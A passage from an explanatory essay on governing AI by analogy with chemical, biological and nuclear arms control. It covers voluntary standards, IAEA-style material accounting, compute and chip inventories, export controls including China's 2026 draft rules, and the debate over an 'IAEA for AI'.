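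Chemists have gone some way towards this with The Hague Ethical Guidelines on the responsible practice of chemistry, which members of an OPCW advisory board helped to write. The guidelines carry no penalties. Research cited by the OPCW's AI group suggests that such codes work best when scientists, policymakers and security specialists keep talking to one another. Leins said such conversations in biology had been less successful than they could have been, but better than nothing.

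The web of prevention depends on professional habits that much of the AI field has yet to form. In another post in the UN series to which Ovink contributed, the underwater roboticist Leonard Günzel wrote that he had never had to take an ethics course, through the end of his master's degree. When he and his fellow students discussed controversial jobs, people said that if they didn't build something, someone else would. Smaller AI companies told Boulanin and colleagues that dual use was rarely a top priority.

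Leins often mentions the Pugwash conferences, where scientists and policymakers meet as individuals, not as representatives of their states. Einstein signed a manifesto against nuclear war shortly before he died in 1955, and others organised the first conference two years later in the Canadian village of Pugwash, so Leins is wrong to say that he set the conferences up as one of his last acts. The meetings gave Soviet and Western scientists a way to discuss arms control during the Cold War. They cannot compel anyone, but people can explore ideas there before their governments are ready to.

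Whistleblower protection can bring out evidence, which the meetings cannot do. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme in breach of the BWC, and Western governments learned much of what they knew about it from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. He had to leave his country to speak safely. Whistleblower laws work only where the government is willing to enforce them against itself, and they are weakest for secret military research. Leins mentioned an American centre for defence nanomaterials that she could not enter without a security clearance, so she had no way of knowing whether anyone oversaw its work.

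In 2023 she also suggested licensing data scientists, an idea she had been discussing with colleagues at Carnegie Council. Data scientists would follow a code of ethics, as doctors do, and lose their licence if they broke it. She admitted that who would police this was "a whole other question". This is the main difficulty, since a doctor's licence matters only because the law stops people without one from practising medicine. Data science has no such restriction, so someone without a licence could go on building models for any employer who didn't ask for one.

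### Why she would keep standards voluntary

Leins was more hopeful about international standards, which she called a soft form of power. She was most excited about ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations should manage AI, which came out in December 2023, a few months after the interview. Under the standard, a company's leaders should set out how they will handle risk, then make sure that staff are trained, document their AI systems and monitor those systems for as long as they are in use. A company can pay an auditor to certify that it does this. The certificate shows that the company has a process for managing risk, not that any particular product is safe.

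When someone asked Leins whether Australia should adopt the AI standards as regulation, she said no, because regulation sets a minimum while a standard encourages organisations to prove their best behaviour. If a government turned the standard into law, companies might treat it as the most they had to do.

That is a reasonable worry, but a voluntary standard appeals most to companies that are already careful. A law can also set the minimum and leave standards as one way to meet it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows officially recognised European standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. Customers can make certification a condition of a contract, which gives companies a commercial reason to follow a standard even without a new law.

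Boulanin and colleagues doubt that voluntary effort will be enough. They describe managing AI's risks as a collective action problem, in which governments have to "level the playing field" so that careful companies do not lose out to careless ones. They want internationally coordinated minimum standards across the field. Leins objects to drawing legal minimums from documents written to describe best practice, but not to legal minimums themselves.

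## Verification, export controls and the IAEA comparison

A legal minimum does little unless someone checks compliance, a problem Kobi Leins dealt with in her work on the chemical and biological weapons treaties. In a 2022 Carnegie Council interview, she said that complying with the Chemical Weapons Convention takes "numerous pieces of legislation", including import and export controls, as well as policing.

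The treaty requires so much domestic law because it binds states, while companies and laboratories hold most of the chemicals. Each member has to write the treaty's bans into its criminal law, apply them to its citizens abroad, and set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW. That authority collects production figures from chemical companies. Customs officers have to recognise listed chemicals because, with minor exceptions, members may not export those on the two strictest lists to countries outside the treaty.

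Leins said that export controls don't help much if nobody reviews what crosses the border. Many small states had joined the weapons treaties without the capacity or political will to carry out these reviews, which she called an enormous undertaking for them. Around 2020, more than 20 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, only about 60 per cent of its members had laws covering everything the OPCW considers basic. She thought almost every remedy depended on funding.

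The matrix she drew up for reviewing domestic compliance was meant to help with this. Carnegie Council's profile of her mentions it in one sentence without describing it, but the UN Security Council uses a similar tool to monitor a 2004 resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The committee for that resolution fills in a table for each country, with a row for each obligation and separate columns for the law and its enforcement. If a country has banned something but set no penalty for it, the table shows a gap. A table for an AI treaty could work the same way, with rows for duties such as registering large data centres.

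Leins expected nanomaterials to be harder to control than ordinary chemicals because inspectors can't see them. In the United States Studies Centre's *Nanomaterials, international standards, AI and data ethics with Dr Kobi Leins* (2023), she said they were very difficult to track and trace, but also hard to make, since proper production takes clean rooms and specialised equipment. If so, governments could monitor the equipment when they can't monitor the product, and many proposals for verifying AI use the same idea. In 2022, she had briefly mentioned another approach, looking at who finances a transfer and who moves the goods.

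### How inspectors check the weapons treaties

The IAEA's basic method is accounting. The operator of a nuclear plant measures the uranium or plutonium in each part of it and reports an itemised list through its government. Inspectors take their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. They then look for a shortfall:

missing material = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

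If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, it should have 110 left. A count of 109.9 may just reflect measurement error. But a shortfall of 8 kilograms would be alarming, because the IAEA estimates that that much might be enough for a bomb.

Accounting only covers material that a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while they checked its declared material. The IAEA responded with an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them look for traces of undeclared work. Most members have since accepted it. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, attributes the agency's effectiveness to cross-checking. Its analysts check a state's reports against inspectors' findings, and both against outside information such as news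 reports, scientific papers and tips from other states.

Because the OPCW can't track all the material in the chemical industry, its members declare each year their production of listed chemicals above certain amounts, along with plants that produce other organic chemicals in bulk. In a normal year, inspectors visit about 240 industrial sites to check that the declarations are right and that nobody is secretly making the most dangerous chemicals. The thresholds are a weak point. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons*, modular factories can switch between products and keep their output just below the reporting threshold.

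A CWC member that suspects another of cheating can also demand an inspection at any site, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No member had used this power by 2025. The OPCW has been more willing to investigate past attacks. In 2020 its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). This was the first time its staff had formally accused a member. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's right to vote.

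Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange reports on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease, but many don't send them and nobody checks those that arrive. Accounting for materials would be little use, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a single vial. In 2022 the members set up a working group to consider measures to strengthen the treaty, including legally binding ones. An inspection system is still a long way off, since in December 2024 the group failed to agree even on two modest additions, one to review scientific developments and one to help members cooperate.

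States have also become less willing to accept inspectors. Uppsala University (2026) counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. *The Unravelling of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (CBRNe World, 2026), by a journalist who had interviewed the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, described Russia's open disregard for the convention and its sustained efforts to undermine the OPCW. An inspection system for AI would therefore go against a long trend.

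### What inspectors could count in AI

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have states limit the computation that anyone may use to train a model. Under such an agreement, companies would have to declare their data centres and the chips inside. Krawec compares these declarations to the itemised lists that nuclear plants submit, and would also include memory, networking and cooling equipment. Companies would report in confidence, as states do to the IAEA.

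Inspectors could visit data centres and count the chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a large cluster uses so much electricity that it needs power lines and cooling equipment visible in satellite images. It is harder to know what the chips are doing, because the same chips can be used to train a prohibited model or to answer customers' questions.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way round this in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors could check whether the snapshots matched the record. A violation would show up as chips missing from the inventory or as work unaccounted for in the developer's records. The scheme is similar to nuclear accounting, but it tracks computing time instead of plutonium. It would require changes to how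 chips operate and a way to protect trade secrets.

Like the modular chemical factories, a developer could also stay just under the limit by splitting the work between several sites. As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability, so members would have to keep lowering the limit. This would probably be hard, judging by how rarely the CWC's lists are updated.

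Training a model produces a file of numbers, called its weights, that fits on a few portable drives. Someone can copy the weights and leave the original in place, much as bacteria can be grown from a small sample, so the theft doesn't leave a shortfall as stealing plutonium does.

| What inspectors would look for | Can they count it? | How could someone evade them? | What can export controls do? |
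| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear material | Yes, by weight and radiation | Build a secret plant, though it may leave traces | Block material and the equipment to make it |
| Listed chemical | Partly, from declarations and samples | Make it in small batches or at an undeclared site | Require permission for shipments |
| AI chips | Yes, from sales records and site visits | Smuggle chips or rent computing time abroad | Block new shipments and slow the growth of large clusters |
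| Copied model weights | No | Copy the file | Deter companies from transferring unpublished weights |

Krawec considered AI versions of 24 IAEA tools and discussed three in detail. She rated the hardware inventory as least feasible for now, because it needs an international body that can compel companies to report. She rated voluntary reporting in the middle. AI developers already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks, and she thinks pressure from governments and researchers could get them to add incident reports or safety test results.

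She was most optimistic about a public database modelled on one the IAEA uses, which gathers news, research papers and company announcements twice a day. Analysts confirm or discard the entries and correct their labels. Independent researchers could build an AI version without anyone's consent. But she rated the tools by how easily people could set them up, and the easier ones would generally reveal less. A public database might record the construction of a data centre, but it would probably miss a secret training run inside it.

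### What export controls can stop

Governments can control exports without inspectors in other countries, but they need other suppliers to cooperate. In the 1980s Iraq bought ingredients for its chemical weapons from Western companies. Australia brought supplier countries together in 1985 to coordinate their controls, and about 40 now use common lists of chemicals, biological agents and equipment.

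The two leading AI powers don't cooperate in this way. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. Nvidia responded to the first version by designing chips for the Chinese market with slower connections, which kept them just within the limits. A year later, the government restricted those chips too. Chip controls can delay a country's progress, but officials have to keep revising them and catching smugglers.

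On 16 October 2026, China published a draft of its own AI controls, which would add 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. According to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), China would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. The prohibitions would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reported that the draft also covers chip design and large computing clusters. Companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

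The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers. This is sensible, because once a company has published a model's weights, people around the world have copies that no government can recover. A government that wants to control weights has to act before their release. Even then, it can punish a company that sends them abroad without permission, but it may never know about a thief who does the same. Controls on chips stay useful for longer because developers keep needing new ones.

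AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) noted another exception. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through programming interfaces, which let customers use a model running on the company's own computers. The company can watch for misuse of this access and cut people off, which it can't do once they have their own copy. But the export rules would not stop a foreign customer from asking the model for help with a poison. They are mainly meant to protect technology that China considers vital to its security and its competition with the United States, whereas the CWC's trade rules are meant to keep certain chemicals away from anyone who might use them as weapons, whichever side they are on.

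### The debate over an IAEA for AI

Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating technology. That spring he and two other OpenAI founders called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict how companies deployed them. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Carnegie Endowment (a separate organisation from Carnegie Council). In Singapore, RSIS (2023) published a proposal for a broader agency, ideally under the UN, that could also help bring American and European rules closer together.

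In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that the comparison fails on technical grounds. Nuclear weapons require special materials that inspectors can detect even in tiny traces. AI is mostly software with many uses, and open-source releases make it even harder to contain. They also saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, though they were writing about the much weaker systems of mid-2023. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) also doubted the comparison, noting that the IAEA gives confidence about particular materials and facilities.

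The usual reply is that advanced AI also has a physical bottleneck. Afina and Lewis acknowledged that training can require heavy investment and supercomputers, and OpenAI's founders had suggested tracking computing power and energy use. This reply holds for the largest training runs, which take place in huge data centres, but not for models whose weights are already public. An agency might detect an attempt to build a more powerful system, but it could not recall a model that had already been released this way.

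In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object that AI differs fundamentally from nuclear technology because it is a general-purpose technology. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) distinguish between the NPT, which is meant to keep states from getting the technology behind a weapon, and the bans on landmines and cluster bombs, which prohibit only the weapon. Nearly every industry has a use for AI, so few governments would accept a treaty that kept the technology from them. A limit on only the largest training runs would affect far fewer people.

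An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would also exempt the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, from compulsory checks. The IAEA's compulsory checks cover states that have renounced nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China choose which of their civilian sites to open to it. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) warns that a government might use advanced AI to develop new biological weapons. An agency that exempted the strongest governments would do little to prevent that.

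The IAEA's record also looks worse than it did in 2023, when Afina and Lewis called its inspections extraordinarily successful and said they had helped to prevent proliferation in Iran "thus far". In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Inspectors then lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Their techniques had worked, since they had measured it accurately before the war, but they no longer had access. Inspectors in data centres would depend just as much on the host government for access.

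### Carnegie Council's alternative

Afina and Lewis preferred other models, including an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments but does not carry out inspections. Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), developed with the engineering association IEEE, took a similar direction. Its main proposal was a Global AI Observatory that would publish an annual report and keep registries of harmful incidents, new applications, the testing history of AI systems, and the origins of data and code. A separate body would promote compliance with global standards but have limited enforcement powers.

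That September, Carnegie Council sent the UN a longer version, *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023). In it, Anja Kaspersen, who had interviewed Leins the year before, cited the IAEA as one of several models and called for binding global rules as the eventual aim, ideally supported by a treaty. She also proposed a "declaration portal", based on arms control practice, where states and companies would have to disclose the AI they were developing and using.

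Declarations without inspections would leave AI governance in roughly the same position as the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. The observatory would mostly report on systems that companies had already released, so it could miss a dangerous one still in training, but it could start sooner than an inspection agency. The UN General Assembly has since adopted a more modest version of the idea. In August 2025 it created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence but has no power to inspect.

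Leins sat on the advisory board of the Carnegie Council programme that produced the framework, but there is no sign that she helped write it. She is not among the 24 listed participants in the workshops behind it, and the September document doesn't name her. Some of the framework's ideas, such as building on existing institutions, resemble hers, but that isn't evidence that she endorsed it.

Leins also does not appear to have taken a public position on an IAEA for AI, so her view can only be inferred. Her compliance work suggests that she would ask what each government could enforce at home. An international agency would rely on national officials to register data centres, license chip exports and punish false declarations. Much of that work would fall on the few countries with the largest data centres, which can afford it. Small states would matter more as transit points for smuggled chips,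 and Leins found that such states often struggle to check what crosses their borders.
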